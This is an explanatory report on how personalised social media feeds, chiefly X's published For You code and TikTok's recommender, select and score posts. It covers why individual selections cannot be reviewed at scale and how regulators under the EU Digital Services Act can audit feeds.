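# Overseeing personalised social media feeds: how posts are chosen for each user, why each choice cannot be reviewed, and how feeds can be audited

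## What a personalised feed is, and who is meant to oversee it

A personalised feed is the stream of posts or videos that a social platform assembles separately for each user. Two people who open TikTok at the same minute will usually see different videos. Software, rather than an editor, chooses the videos by predicting from each person's past behaviour which ones they are likely to watch or respond to. TikTok (2023) tells users that each person's For You feed, the app's main screen, is unique, although some popular videos may appear in many people's feeds.

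A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees. Facebook, YouTube, X, Reddit, Amazon and Netflix all run one. A selection is the choice of one item for one user at one moment, so a person who swipes through forty videos has received forty selections, and one video shown to forty people also counts as forty. Calling something a selection does not imply manipulation, which would require evidence beyond the fact that the software made a selection.

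Selection starts with engagement signals, the recorded actions that the system learns from, such as a like, a reply or the time someone spends on a video before swiping. Users give some of these signals unintentionally. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues point out in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* that TikTok starts drawing inferences from signals such as watch time instead of having new users first choose friends or accounts to follow, which leaves them with less explicit control over what they see.

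A ranking model uses those signals to predict how the user will react to each candidate (an item the system has retrieved for possible inclusion in the feed), and the system computes the candidate's score from these predictions. TikTok describes its score as an estimate of how likely the user is to interact with a video. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, summarises the method as looking up how similar people reacted to similar posts and expecting the same reaction again. The prediction is often wrong for any one person. By the essay's figures, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that most platforms recommend to them, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. According to the essay, the predictions are powerful because they do much better across millions of people.

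To judge whether a personalised feed shows too much of something, an overseer has to compare it with another feed, called the baseline feed. A common choice is a chronological feed, with the newest posts from followed accounts at the top. This works tolerably on a platform where people follow many accounts, but badly for a new TikTok user who follows nobody, because the chronological feed would be empty. Whoever chooses the baseline therefore has to justify the choice.

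### From newest first to predicted engagement

In the 2000s, Facebook and Twitter users saw almost only posts from accounts they had subscribed to. Resharing, which came later, let a post spread from person to person far beyond its author's followers. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes Facebook's 2010 ranking formula, EdgeRank, as hand-written by engineers. An item scored higher if the user had recently interacted with the person who posted it, if it was of a type that engineers thought engaging (photos above text, for example), and if it was new. The feed was still roughly chronological. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, which filled the site with misleading thumbnails; it then switched to expected watch time. Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016. Facebook had long since replaced EdgeRank with machine learning when it adopted a score called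 "meaningful social interactions" in 2018. According to the essay's reconstruction from company statements and leaked documents, a model predicted the probability that a user would like, comment on or otherwise interact with an item. The system multiplied each probability by a weight that staff had set, added the results, and adjusted the total for how close the user was to the poster. TikTok went furthest, with a main feed that hardly depends on whom the user follows, and Instagram and Facebook have been moving in the same direction.

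The business reason for ranking by engagement is that platforms sell their users' attention to advertisers. According to a comparison of five platforms' feeds from the Knight First Amendment Institute, early growth came from adding users, but by the mid-2010s the companies needed to earn more from each one. A ranked feed let them do that because they could tune it for longer sessions, more interaction and more visits per day. What they tune for depends partly on what they sell. YouTube and TikTok mostly charge advertisers per view, so time matters most to them, while Facebook and X more often charge for an action such as a click. There is also a technical reason, which would apply even to a company with better motives. A platform may want its users to be satisfied in five years' time, but it has no good way to measure what one selection contributes to that. It learns within seconds whether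 the user watched, so it uses engagement as a substitute for the goals it can't measure when it chooses a post. Platforms also have to put posts in some order, and users are likely to miss those at the bottom. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

### Reviewing an item and reviewing a selection

In an item review, a person or software checks whether a post or video breaks the law or the platform's own rules. The platform does this once per item, however many people later see it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022), the EU law on online platforms, treats this work as separate from recommending. It defines content moderation by its aim of finding and dealing with illegal or rule-breaking content, and defines a recommender system as an automated system that suggests or prioritises information.

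In an invented example, a moderator passes a video in which a woman describes what she eats on a strict diet, because it breaks no rule. The recommender system then selects it a million times. One viewer gets it because he watches recipes to the end, another because people with a history like hers watched it, and a third because the system has little data on him and is testing what he will watch. A fourth viewer is sixteen and has already lingered on eleven similar videos that evening. The moderator's decision was right for all four, but nobody can tell by reviewing the video again whether it should have been selected for the fourth, because that depends on who is watching and on the other eleven videos.

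Almost nobody reviews a feed's selections. The software makes each one just before the next video plays, and usually only the user ever sees the result. *Systemic risk*, from the advertising trade publication PPC Land, separates two legal questions. Whether a single post is illegal is a matter for moderation, while the DSA's risk duties concern whether the recommender, the advertising system and the interface together spread such posts at scale. Regulators have begun to bring cases on the second question. In preliminary findings of 6 November 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, objected to TikTok repeatedly showing people videos on sensitive topics they had engaged with before, such as body image. NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes* reports both the findings and TikTok's reply that the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate".

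Moderation and ranking partly overlap. A platform can leave a post up but demote it, ranking it lower so that fewer people see it, and the DSA counts demotion as moderation. Some platforms also use a score for how likely a post is to be hate speech when ranking posts. In both cases, a judgement about what a post contains changes many selections at once, but it doesn't establish whether the post suited the person who received it.

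### What the DSA covers

The DSA applies to online intermediaries that serve people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties fall on services that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, a law firm's note, puts the total at 28 after the designations of 31 August 2026. The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* gives YouTube 416.6 million monthly users in the EU, TikTok 135.9 million and X 115.1 million, by the companies' own counts. These companies must assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and again before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A systemic risk is a harm to society or to fundamental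 rights that stems from how a service works or how people use it. The Act lists four kinds: the spread of illegal content; negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child; negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Only the first kind requires content to be illegal. For all four, the company must consider whether the design of its recommender system contributes to the risk. Where it finds a risk, it must take reasonable and effective measures, which may include testing and changing the recommender.

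### Who can look, and at what

Platform staff have the fullest view of the feed. They can read the code, inspect the models, look up what the system served and how users responded, and run trials on live feeds. But records of taps and viewing time do not show how the feed affected people's lives. Staff also work for the company that sells users' attention, and little of what they learn is published. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay identified only two published studies in which a major platform examined the effects of its own algorithms.

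The DSA also obliges the largest platforms to hire and pay independent auditors. These auditors have inside access and a right to ask for data and explanations, but they depend on the company's staff to help them find what they need.

Regulators have powers that no auditor has. For the largest services, the main regulator is the European Commission, which works with a national authority, the Digital Services Coordinator, in each member state. Either can demand the documents behind a company's risk assessment, which the company must keep for at least three years. The Commission can go further. In January 2025, according to its list of enforcement steps, it ordered X to preserve documents and asked for access to X's APIs, the interfaces through which one program gets data from another. *Recommender systems research under the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act* (Vinagre, Gómez and Fernández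 Llorca, 2024) describes how the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) helps the Commission supervise these platforms and takes part in investigations. Regulators can see many documents and some data, but they have to know what to ask for.

Most outside researchers infer how the system works from what the app serves to accounts they run themselves, or to volunteers who share their records. The DSA also gives some of them a route to platform data. How much researchers can learn in these ways is disputed. The Knight First Amendment Institute comparison of feeds likens the situation to car safety before independent crash tests, and holds that nobody outside the major companies can currently collect meaningful data on outcomes. That may be too strong a claim about some outside methods, but it is true that outsiders can often see what a feed served and much less often what happened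 to the user afterwards.

Only users themselves see the posts chosen for them in order and in context. They do not see the posts that were considered but not chosen, or other people's feeds, so a user who notices a run of videos about dieting cannot tell whether everyone is getting them. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, every online platform under the relevant part of the DSA must give users some transparency about how its recommender works. Very large platforms must also offer at least one version of the recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone likes or will do. That version may also give an overseer a baseline feed on the same platform.

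### The questions, in order

Overseers in any of these positions have roughly the same questions to answer. The order matters, because later answers are hard to interpret without the earlier ones.

1. How did this feed come to contain these items? An overseer needs to know which signals, predictions and hand-set rules lie behind a selection before judging it.
2. How many selections does the system make, and what share of them could anyone examine?
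3. What would count as manipulation, or as harm, and against which baseline feed?
4. What does the system serve to different kinds of people, as far as an outsider can observe?
5. Does the feed change what people do, believe or want, or does it mostly follow what they wanted already?
6. Which part of the code or the model produces the pattern?
7. What evidence can only the company supply, and who has the legal power to demand it?
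8. Once the company has changed the feed, did the selections change in the way it promised, and are the people who use it any better off?

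## Tracing how one feed is put together

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind For You, the feed that users see first when they open the app. An overseer can therefore follow one request from the moment someone opens the app to the finished list of posts. X has published two code bases, which are easy to confuse. The older one, twitter/the-algorithm, came out in March 2023. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited it, count only two substantive updates since then, in July 2023 and September 2025. The newer one, xai-org/x-algorithm, is a rewrite that X announced on 20 January 2026. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to repeat the release every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026).

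X updated the 2026 code on 15 May. On 13 August it added the weights it uses in production, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The August version is reportedly 10 to 15 times larger than the previous release, a figure Kumari repeats in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Neither code base is complete, and publishing code does not prove that X runs exactly that code.

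### One request, step by step

Suppose a user named Marta opens X. Her phone sends a request to a service called Home Mixer, which coordinates the rest of the process. According to X (2026), the request then goes through seven steps in the May version of the 2026 code.

1. Home Mixer fetches Marta's context, which consists mainly of her recent actions (what she liked, replied to, shared and so on) and the list of accounts she follows. The May update added the topics she follows, the people who follow her back, her IP address and a record of what X has already served her.
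2. It gathers candidates from two main sources. Thunder, a store of recent posts, returns those from accounts Marta follows. Phoenix, the machine-learning part of the system, searches for promising posts by everyone else.
3. It looks up details of each candidate, such as the text, the images, the author and the length of any video.
4. It removes duplicates, Marta's own posts, posts that are too old, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, posts containing words she has muted, and paywalled posts she can't open.
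5. Phoenix predicts how likely Marta is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining candidate. The system combines these predictions into a score and adjusts it.
6. It sorts the candidates by score and keeps those at the top.
7. It filters once more, removing deleted posts, spam and violent or gory material, and keeps only one branch of any conversation.

The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code by a developer who used AI to help read it. The other 15 are spares, because the last filter usually removes some posts. In the older code, Bekavac and Mayer found a pool of about 1,700 candidates, and about 35 sources for posts from accounts the user does not follow.

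Knowing the order of the steps helps explain why a post did not appear. Suppose Marta never sees her local councillor's posts. If she follows him, Thunder has probably found the posts, so the likely explanations are a filter or a low score. If she doesn't follow him, Phoenix may never have retrieved them, in which case they would have no score and the ranking formula would not explain their absence. The last filter may also drop a post from other users' feeds but show it to the councillor's followers, because in the August code, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X applies 26 fewer visibility checks when the viewer follows the author.

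### Finding candidates among millions of posts

Phoenix has to search millions of posts for Marta in the time it takes a feed to load. Running a large model on every post would be too slow, so Phoenix starts with a two-tower model, which needs less computation. X (2026) describes the design in its January notes on Phoenix.

The towers are two neural networks. The user tower turns X's data about Marta, including her recent actions, into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like coordinates. The candidate tower does the same for each post. Training adjusts both networks so that a user's embedding is close to those of posts the user is likely to engage with. The system measures closeness by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, which gives the dot product.

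Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with Marta at (0.8, 0.6) and a post about cycling at (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. For a post about cryptocurrency at (−0.6, 0.8), it would be 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Phoenix scales every embedding to length 1, so the highest possible dot product is 1, and it retrieves the posts with the highest dot products. Real embeddings have many more numbers. The small working version of Phoenix in X's May release, which outsiders can run, uses 256.

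The design is fast because the towers work separately. X can compute a post's embedding before Marta opens the app and reuse it for every user. When her request arrives, the system computes only her embedding and searches for the post embeddings closest to it. The search is approximate, which saves time but can miss a few posts that an exhaustive search would find. X's January notes put the number of candidates left after this step at hundreds in one place and thousands in another.

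Comparing a summary of Marta with a summary of the post makes retrieval faster but less accurate, because any detail the summaries lose cannot affect the result. The summaries also make retrieval hard to review. No single number in an embedding represents an interest in dieting, for example, so an overseer can't look up whether X has put Marta in such a category. The overseer can, however, change her history, run the search again and compare the candidates that come back.

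Marta can change her own results in a similar way, though perhaps not as fast as she would like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that her embedding in the August code combines her recent actions with a longer-lasting representation that X has learned for her account. A week of different behaviour should change which posts Phoenix finds, but the longer-lasting representation will still affect the results.

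### Scoring each candidate separately

The ranking model is slower and more precise. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it takes in a sequence of Marta, her history and the candidates. Each entry in the history combines a post, its author, what Marta did with it and where in the app she saw it. Through a process called attention, a transformer computes its output for each element by drawing on other elements, in proportions that it learns during training.

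X restricts attention with a mask, a table that sets which parts of the input the model can use when processing each part. When Phoenix scores a candidate post, it can use information about Marta, her history and the candidate itself, but not the other candidates. A post about trains therefore gets the same score for Marta whether or not a post about a royal wedding is in the same batch.

X's stated reasons for this include consistency and the ability to store scores. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code keeps up to 750 positively scored candidates for 180 seconds. If Marta refreshes within that time and at least 500 are available, the system builds the new feed from them without running the usual retrieval and scoring. So a like she gave a minute ago may have no effect on what she sees next. Anyone testing how X responds to a user's behaviour should wait more than three minutes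 before reading the result.

The mask makes an overseer's work easier in one respect, because explaining a post's score requires knowing only the user, the post and the model. But it also prevents the model from accounting for repetition among candidates. If twenty candidates all recommend the same diet, Phoenix scores each one independently of the other nineteen. All twenty scores also depend on the same history, so if Marta has lingered on diet posts before, all twenty are likely to score higher. Any variety in her feed has to come from the adjustments that X makes after scoring.

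### From predictions to a score

The May version lists 15 predictions. Eleven are for actions that X treats as good signs: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, opening the author's profile, watching a video, enlarging a photo, sharing, dwelling (staying on the post) and following the author. The other four are for marking a post "not interested" and for blocking, muting or reporting. X combines them with this formula:

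**score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)**

Σ means the system adds up the products for all the actions. X chooses the weights, which are positive for actions that are good signs and negative for bad ones.

This example uses three actions, with invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a block. Phoenix has made predictions for Marta about two posts.

| | Like (weight 1) | Reply (weight 10) | Block (weight −50) | Score |
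|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A: probability | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | |
| Post A: weight × probability | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.01 | **0.14** |
| Post B: probability | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.001 | |
| Post B: weight × probability | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.05 | **0.19** |

Post B ranks higher than post A because more people would reply to it. Among 10,000 people with the same predictions as Marta, 200 would reply to post B and 50 to post A. Post A would get more likes, 1,000 against 400, and fewer people would block its author, two against ten. The formula doesn't distinguish between kinds of reply, so post B might be a good question about gardening or an insult that people can't resist answering.

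Suppose another user, Jonas, has the same probabilities as Marta except that he is half as likely to reply to either post. Post A scores 0.10 + 0.025 − 0.01 = 0.115 for him, and post B scores 0.04 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.09. The order reverses, and Jonas sees post A first.

X could also have reversed the order for Marta, without any change in her behaviour, by cutting the weight of a reply from 10 to 5. Her scores would then be exactly the same as Jonas's current ones. (With the other weights fixed, the two posts tie when the reply weight is about 6.7.) Somebody who sees only the feeds can't tell whether the order changed because X's predictions about the user changed or because X staff lowered the weight of replies. To find out, an overseer needs the predictions and weights from the time of the request.

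In its May notes, X claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and to rely mainly on the transformer instead. That may fairly describe how the system makes its predictions, but people at X, not the model, decide that a reply is worth ten likes, and that choice affects every user's feed at once.

### The weights X has published

The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists real values from the August version of the 2026 code: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, and 20 for copying the link. A reply weighs ten times as much as a like, as in the invented example. The ratio was higher in the 2023 release. Bekavac and Mayer cite an analysis by Solomon Messing in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and 150 times as much if the post's author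 then engaged with the reply.

The formula in the August code multiplies the weight of each action by the chance that this particular viewer will take it. It does not count the likes or reports that a post has already received. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this is why one report does not cancel out 468 likes, a figure people reached by dividing the weight of a report, −234, by the weight of a like, 0.5. A viewer is far less likely to report a post than to like it. If Marta has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.001% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report takes away about 0.002. X needs a very large weight for reports because otherwise such small probabilities would make no difference. Coordinated reports might still harm a post in other ways, such as through moderation or the data from which the model learns.

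Small weights can mislead as well. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists the weight for viewing time as only 0.004 per second, compared with 20 for a copied link, but users spend some time on almost every post and copy very few links. If the weights are applied directly to the predictions, an expected ten seconds of viewing adds 0.04 to a post's score, more than the 0.025 from a 5% chance of a like. The comparison is rough because, as the walk-through warns, X may rescale the predictions first. It is still a reason not to conclude from the weights alone that viewing time matters little. An overseer would want to know how much each action contributes to scores on average, which depends on the predictions as well as the weights.

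A larger penalty weight does not always mean that X has become stricter. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI model, reports that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December 2026, and describes this as a higher penalty. But Mick also reports that the weight for a like had reached 0.708 by then, up from the 0.5 that others found in August. The "not interested" weight therefore fell from about 86 times the size of the like weight to about 79 times. Only the ratios between weights matter for ranking, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number would leave the order of the weighted sums unchanged. Mick's figures are one person's unverified reading of the code, but the same arithmetic applies to any platform that announces it has "doubled the penalty" for something.

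### Adjustments after the sum

X adjusts the weighted sum before arriving at a final score. In the May version, it reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjusts those of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found the values in the August code. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows.

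These factors can decide close cases without any change in the post or in Marta's likely reaction to it. If she follows the author of post A but not the author of post B, B's score drops from 0.19 to 0.1425, just above A's 0.14. If B is instead the second post by an author she follows, its score drops to about 0.119 and it ranks below A.

Three other rules in the August code have purposes that go beyond predicting reactions:

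- When two people follow each other, the weight of a reply to their original posts rises from 5 to 20. A friend's post benefits only if Phoenix thinks the user might reply to it.
- The system can lift one post by a small account towards places 15 and 16 in the feed. The account must have fewer than 1,000 followers and the post fewer than 1,000 views. This lets X find out how people react to posts that it has hardly shown to anyone.
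- Among roughly the top 150 posts, the system penalises those that are too similar to one another. A setting of 0.65 determines the balance, where 1 would mean that only the score counts.

Even then the order is not final, because the software that inserts advertisements may move posts so that each advertisement sits beside suitable material.

The older code has comparable factors but combines them differently. Bekavac and Mayer traced a reply by an author the viewer did not follow. With the default values, the code cut its score by a quarter because it was a reply and by a quarter again because it came from outside the viewer's network, leaving 56.25% of the original score. Any description of how X treats replies therefore needs to include the code base and the date.

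### How a reaction changes the next feed

Marta stops at a post about a flood and reads it for forty seconds because her sister lives nearby. X records the time but not her reason for stopping. Once any stored scores have expired, her next request includes this action in her history. It can move her embedding, which changes the candidates that Phoenix retrieves, and it can raise the probabilities that the ranking model gives to similar posts. More posts about floods appear, so she has more chances to stop at one, and X records each stop.

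This is a feedback loop, because the system's output affects its later input. As a hypothetical example, suppose a feed starts with equal numbers of posts on cycling and politics, and a user reacts to 6% of the politics posts and 4% of the cycling posts. If each topic's share of the next feed equals its share of the reactions to the last one, politics rises from 50% of the feed to 60%, then to 69%, 77% and 84%. After four rounds, a modest difference in interest has produced a feed that is mostly politics, although the user's interests have not changed.

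Several things work against this loop in X's feed. The user may get bored, and the predicted probabilities then fall. Posts from accounts she follows keep arriving whatever she last read, and the adjustments for variety and for small accounts bring in other material. She can also mark posts "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight that Twitter gave to negative feedback in 2023, because a user who spends some time teaching the system what she doesn't want can improve her feed. It added that clearer controls would be far better.

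These brakes do not fully solve the problem that X learns only from posts it has shown. If cycling falls to a small share of the feed, the system collects little new evidence about whether the user still likes it, so a low prediction can persist largely untested. An overseer may find that a feed matches a user's recorded behaviour, but earlier feeds partly determined what behaviour could be recorded.

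### When the model itself changes

So far the model has stayed fixed while Marta's history changed. Platforms also retrain their models on new reactions. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. After retraining, the same user with the same history may get different scores for the same posts. Marta's reactions can also change the scores posts get for strangers, because the model is trained on everybody's behaviour.

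X changes its system often. Bekavac and Mayer quote Musk as saying in March 2023 that the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, although the older public code has had only those two substantive updates. For the 2026 code, Mick lists five different weights for "not interested" between August and early December. In October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two more changes to the recommendations. A two-month test may measure several versions of the system, so its results need dates.

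TikTok has even more reason to learn quickly, because it relies so little on followed accounts that it has no equivalent of Thunder to supply suitable posts to a new user. In a 2022 paper, engineers at ByteDance, which created TikTok, described a system called Monolith that is designed to learn quickly. Monolith keeps training on the stream of user actions while the model is in use, whereas a conventional system trains on a large batch of past data before the finished model goes into service. Every few minutes, Monolith copies updated embeddings to the machines that serve recommendations, but only for users and items with new activity. It updates the rest of the network, which changes more slowly, about once a day.

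Monolith also stores embeddings differently from Phoenix. X finds an embedding with several hash functions, formulas that convert an identifier, such as a user's number, into positions in a table of limited size. Two users can share a position, but using several functions makes them unlikely to share every position. Monolith gives each identifier its own entry and saves space by leaving out rare identifiers and deleting inactive ones. Monolith's engineers accepted a small risk of losing recent updates when a machine fails, in return for faster learning.

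The paper names BytePlus Recommend, a service that ByteDance sells to other companies, as a product that uses Monolith. The paper is therefore good evidence of what ByteDance can do, but weaker evidence of how TikTok's feed works today. If TikTok does work this way, it has no single finished model to give an auditor. To reconstruct why a teenager got a certain video at 9.14 p.m., TikTok would need to have saved the predictions from that minute or a copy of the model's parameters at that time.

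### Language models in the feed

X calls Phoenix "Grok-based", after the chatbot of xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Musk founded. Phoenix uses Grok's transformer design, which X adapted from the published code of Grok-1, but it is not a chatbot that reads each post and decides who should see it. A language model predicts the next word from the words before it, and Phoenix similarly uses a sequence of actions to predict what the user will do with each candidate post. It represents posts and authors by embeddings that it looks up from their identifiers, and it receives no written instructions. Engineers at Meta described a related approach in 2024, in which a model treats a user's past actions as a sequence and learns to predict what comes next.

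X also uses language models that do read posts. The 2025 update to the older code included a component that attaches 13 labels and scores from Grok to each post, covering matters such as spam, violence, low quality and topic. Bekavac and Mayer found that four filters could use them to remove posts, but that the whole component is switched off in the published settings, so the code does not show whether X uses it. The May update to the 2026 code added Grox, a service that sorts posts into categories, detects spam and helps to enforce X's rules. X left the systems that use Grok to predict rule violations out of the August release. According to Kumari, X explained that publishing them would help people to evade the rules.

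One of these labels could greatly change a post's score. According to Mick's reading, X added a Grok label in November for posts that appear to fish for replies, but the system did not check it when building a feed until a release in early December. X says, in a description Mick quotes, that predicted replies then do not count when the system ranks a labelled post. If Post B from the earlier example were labelled, it would lose the 0.20 it gets from replies and fall from 0.19 to −0.01. Mick could not confirm that X had switched on the final step, because one setting is missing from the public code. If it is on, a single label, correct or mistaken, changes the post's score for every user who might have seen it. An overseer could at least check the labels by ordinary item review, reading a sample of labelled posts and counting how many really were fishing for replies.

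Meta intends to bring reading and ranking closer together. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, as telling investors on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that the company was "working on merging LLMs [large language models] with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising. Meta might use a language model to describe posts and pass the descriptions to a ranking model, in which case an overseer could still ask for the descriptions, the predictions and the weights separately. Or it might train one model to read the posts and put them in order directly. There might then be no written weights to ask for, such as how much a reply counts compared with a like.

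## Counting the selections, and why nobody can review each one

Item review cannot establish whether a video suited the person who received it, and a platform makes too many selections for people to check each one as well. The amount of work depends on how many people open the app in a day, how many videos each person sees, and how long a reviewer needs for one selection. Outsiders don't know these numbers exactly, but only an enormous error in estimating them would change the conclusion.

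### How many selections TikTok makes in a day

TikTok is a good test case because its main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations. The DSA makes very large platforms publish user and moderator numbers twice a year. According to Social Media Today, TikTok's August 2026 disclosure gave 189 million monthly users in the EU and 3,738 moderators. (The 135.9 million on the Commission's list of designated services is an older count.)

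TikTok has 30.6 million monthly users in France, where average use is 93 minutes a day, according to the French news site Socialmag. Individual use varies widely. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) summarises a Washington Post study of 800 American users. Over five months, light users went from 32 minutes a day to 71, while heavy users stayed at around four hours.

The time per video is the weakest input, and thirty seconds is a round figure between two measurements. *SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos more efficiently, collected viewing histories from 100 regular TikTok users, who saw an average of 332 videos a day. Over 93 minutes, that would be 17 seconds per video, but regular users probably spend more than 93 minutes a day on the app. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), 42 automated accounts watched about 64% of each video,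 or roughly 50 seconds of an average 79. However, the researchers' program decided when to swipe, and people may be less patient.

At 30 seconds each, 93 minutes is 186 selections. Multiplied by 30.6 million monthly users, that is 5.7 billion selections a day in France. This total is too high, because some monthly users open the app only once or twice a month. The table therefore also shows the result if half of them open it on a given day, which is an assumption, not a published figure. The table applies the French average to the whole EU and allows 10 seconds per review, so one person can review 2,880 selections in an eight-hour shift without a break.

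| TikTok | France | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 30.6 million | 189 million |
| Selections a day if all of them open the app | 5.7 billion | 35.2 billion |
| Reviewers needed | 2.0 million | 12.2 million |
| Selections a day if half of them do | 2.8 billion | 17.6 billion |
| Reviewers needed | 1.0 million | 6.1 million |

If they did nothing else, TikTok's 3,738 moderators could check about 10.8 million selections a day, or one in 1,600 on the lower estimate for the EU. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, they could check only one in 160. TikTok is also not hiring towards the number of moderators it would need to check every selection. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reported 6,354 moderators for the first half of 2024, with no Maltese or Irish specialists among them.

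The monthly user counts may be too high. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with official statistics. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Its owner, Google, attributes this to limits on tracking people across devices, although the figures cover only signed-in users.

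### Selections compared with items

Even item review is too much for people to do by hand. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) estimated that users around the world posted 269 million videos in 24 hours in April 2024, averaging about 20 seconds each. Checking each one for 10 seconds would take about 94,000 reviewers. TikTok uses software for most of this work. According to Social Media Today, it removed around 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, and no human reviewed the decision in 94.1% of cases. But even the lower estimate of selections in the EU alone is 65 times the number of new posts worldwide.

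The DSA requires platforms to file a statement of reasons in a public database when they restrict a post because it is illegal or breaks their rules. These statements give some idea of what a record of selections would involve. Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million of them from the eight platforms in six months, or about 3.4 million a day. The platforms struggle to file even these. The median statement from TikTok arrived 17.6 days after the decision, and the median from X after 30.9 days. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its rules, but the database held only 170,000 of them. Platforms don't have to file statements for recommendations. If they did, TikTok would have to file more than 17 billion a day in the EU.

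Other platforms work at a similar scale. YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026) reports that YouTube Shorts, the company's short-video service, averages 200 billion views a day worldwide. Reviewing all of those views would take 69 million people, although some views probably come from searches, links and replays rather than from the feed choosing a post.

Twitter's figures from 2023 describe its old system, but they are unusually complete. Twitter said that people posted roughly 500 million tweets a day and that it delivered over 150 billion, or about 300 for every tweet posted. The program that assembled the For You feed ran about 5 billion times a day. Each run took 220 seconds of processor time, but the user waited less than 1.5 seconds on average because many processors shared the work.

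### What more reviewers could not see

Even if TikTok hired the six million people, a reviewer who saw only the twelfth diet video chosen for the sixteen-year-old in the earlier example would have no reason to reject it. Neither that video nor the eleven before it broke any rule. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports the Commission's view, in its November 2026 findings, that repeated exposure to such material may deepen body dissatisfaction or worsen an existing eating disorder.

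Some of the harms that regulators look for come from how an app is designed and used, rather than from the videos themselves. In a press release of 6 February, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission objects to infinite scrolling and autoplay as well as to the recommender. TikTok had also disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, according to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026). A reviewer could approve every video that a child watched between midnight and three in the morning without detecting compulsive use.

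The reviewer could look at the whole session. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) analysed donated TikTok histories and found that sessions averaged 22 to 31 videos. If reviewing a session took a minute instead of 10 seconds, the EU would need 37 million reviewers. They would also have to agree on how many diet videos were too many. A fixed limit, such as three in any twenty, would be more consistent than their separate judgements, and software could apply it. This limit would be a change to the feed's design, and an overseer can test whether it works without approving every selection.

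The Commission's investigation shows that an overseer can find patterns by reviewing a tiny part of the total, if the sample is good. According to Socialmag, the Commission analysed several tens of thousands of videos with help from psychologists. On the lower estimate, TikTok makes about 33,000 selections a second in France, so the Commission looked at roughly as many videos as the French feed delivers in a few seconds. Its analysis cannot show that the selections nobody looked at were acceptable.

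A reviewer would also need to know what the user would otherwise have seen. Twitter's 2023 system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for each request. If the reviewer rejects a diet video, the system moves to the next candidate, which may be another diet video. A dull news report that the reviewer approves may be the best post available, or it may have displaced something the user would have valued more. To find out, the reviewer would have to go through the other candidates, and do so again for every selection.

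The effect of a selection also depends on the viewer. The same twelve videos might distress one sixteen-year-old and bore another who is writing a school essay about diet culture, even though their viewing histories look identical. To tell them apart, a reviewer would want more information about them, and TikTok holds a lot of it. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) lists what users receive when they ask for their data, including every search, comment, purchase and private message, and every login with its IP address. The researchers used software to remove the messages, purchases and IP addresses before 347 volunteers handed over their records. If millions of reviewers read the full records, the invasion of privacy would be far worse than the harm most of the selections under review could do, and the reviewers still wouldn't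 know how each viewer felt.

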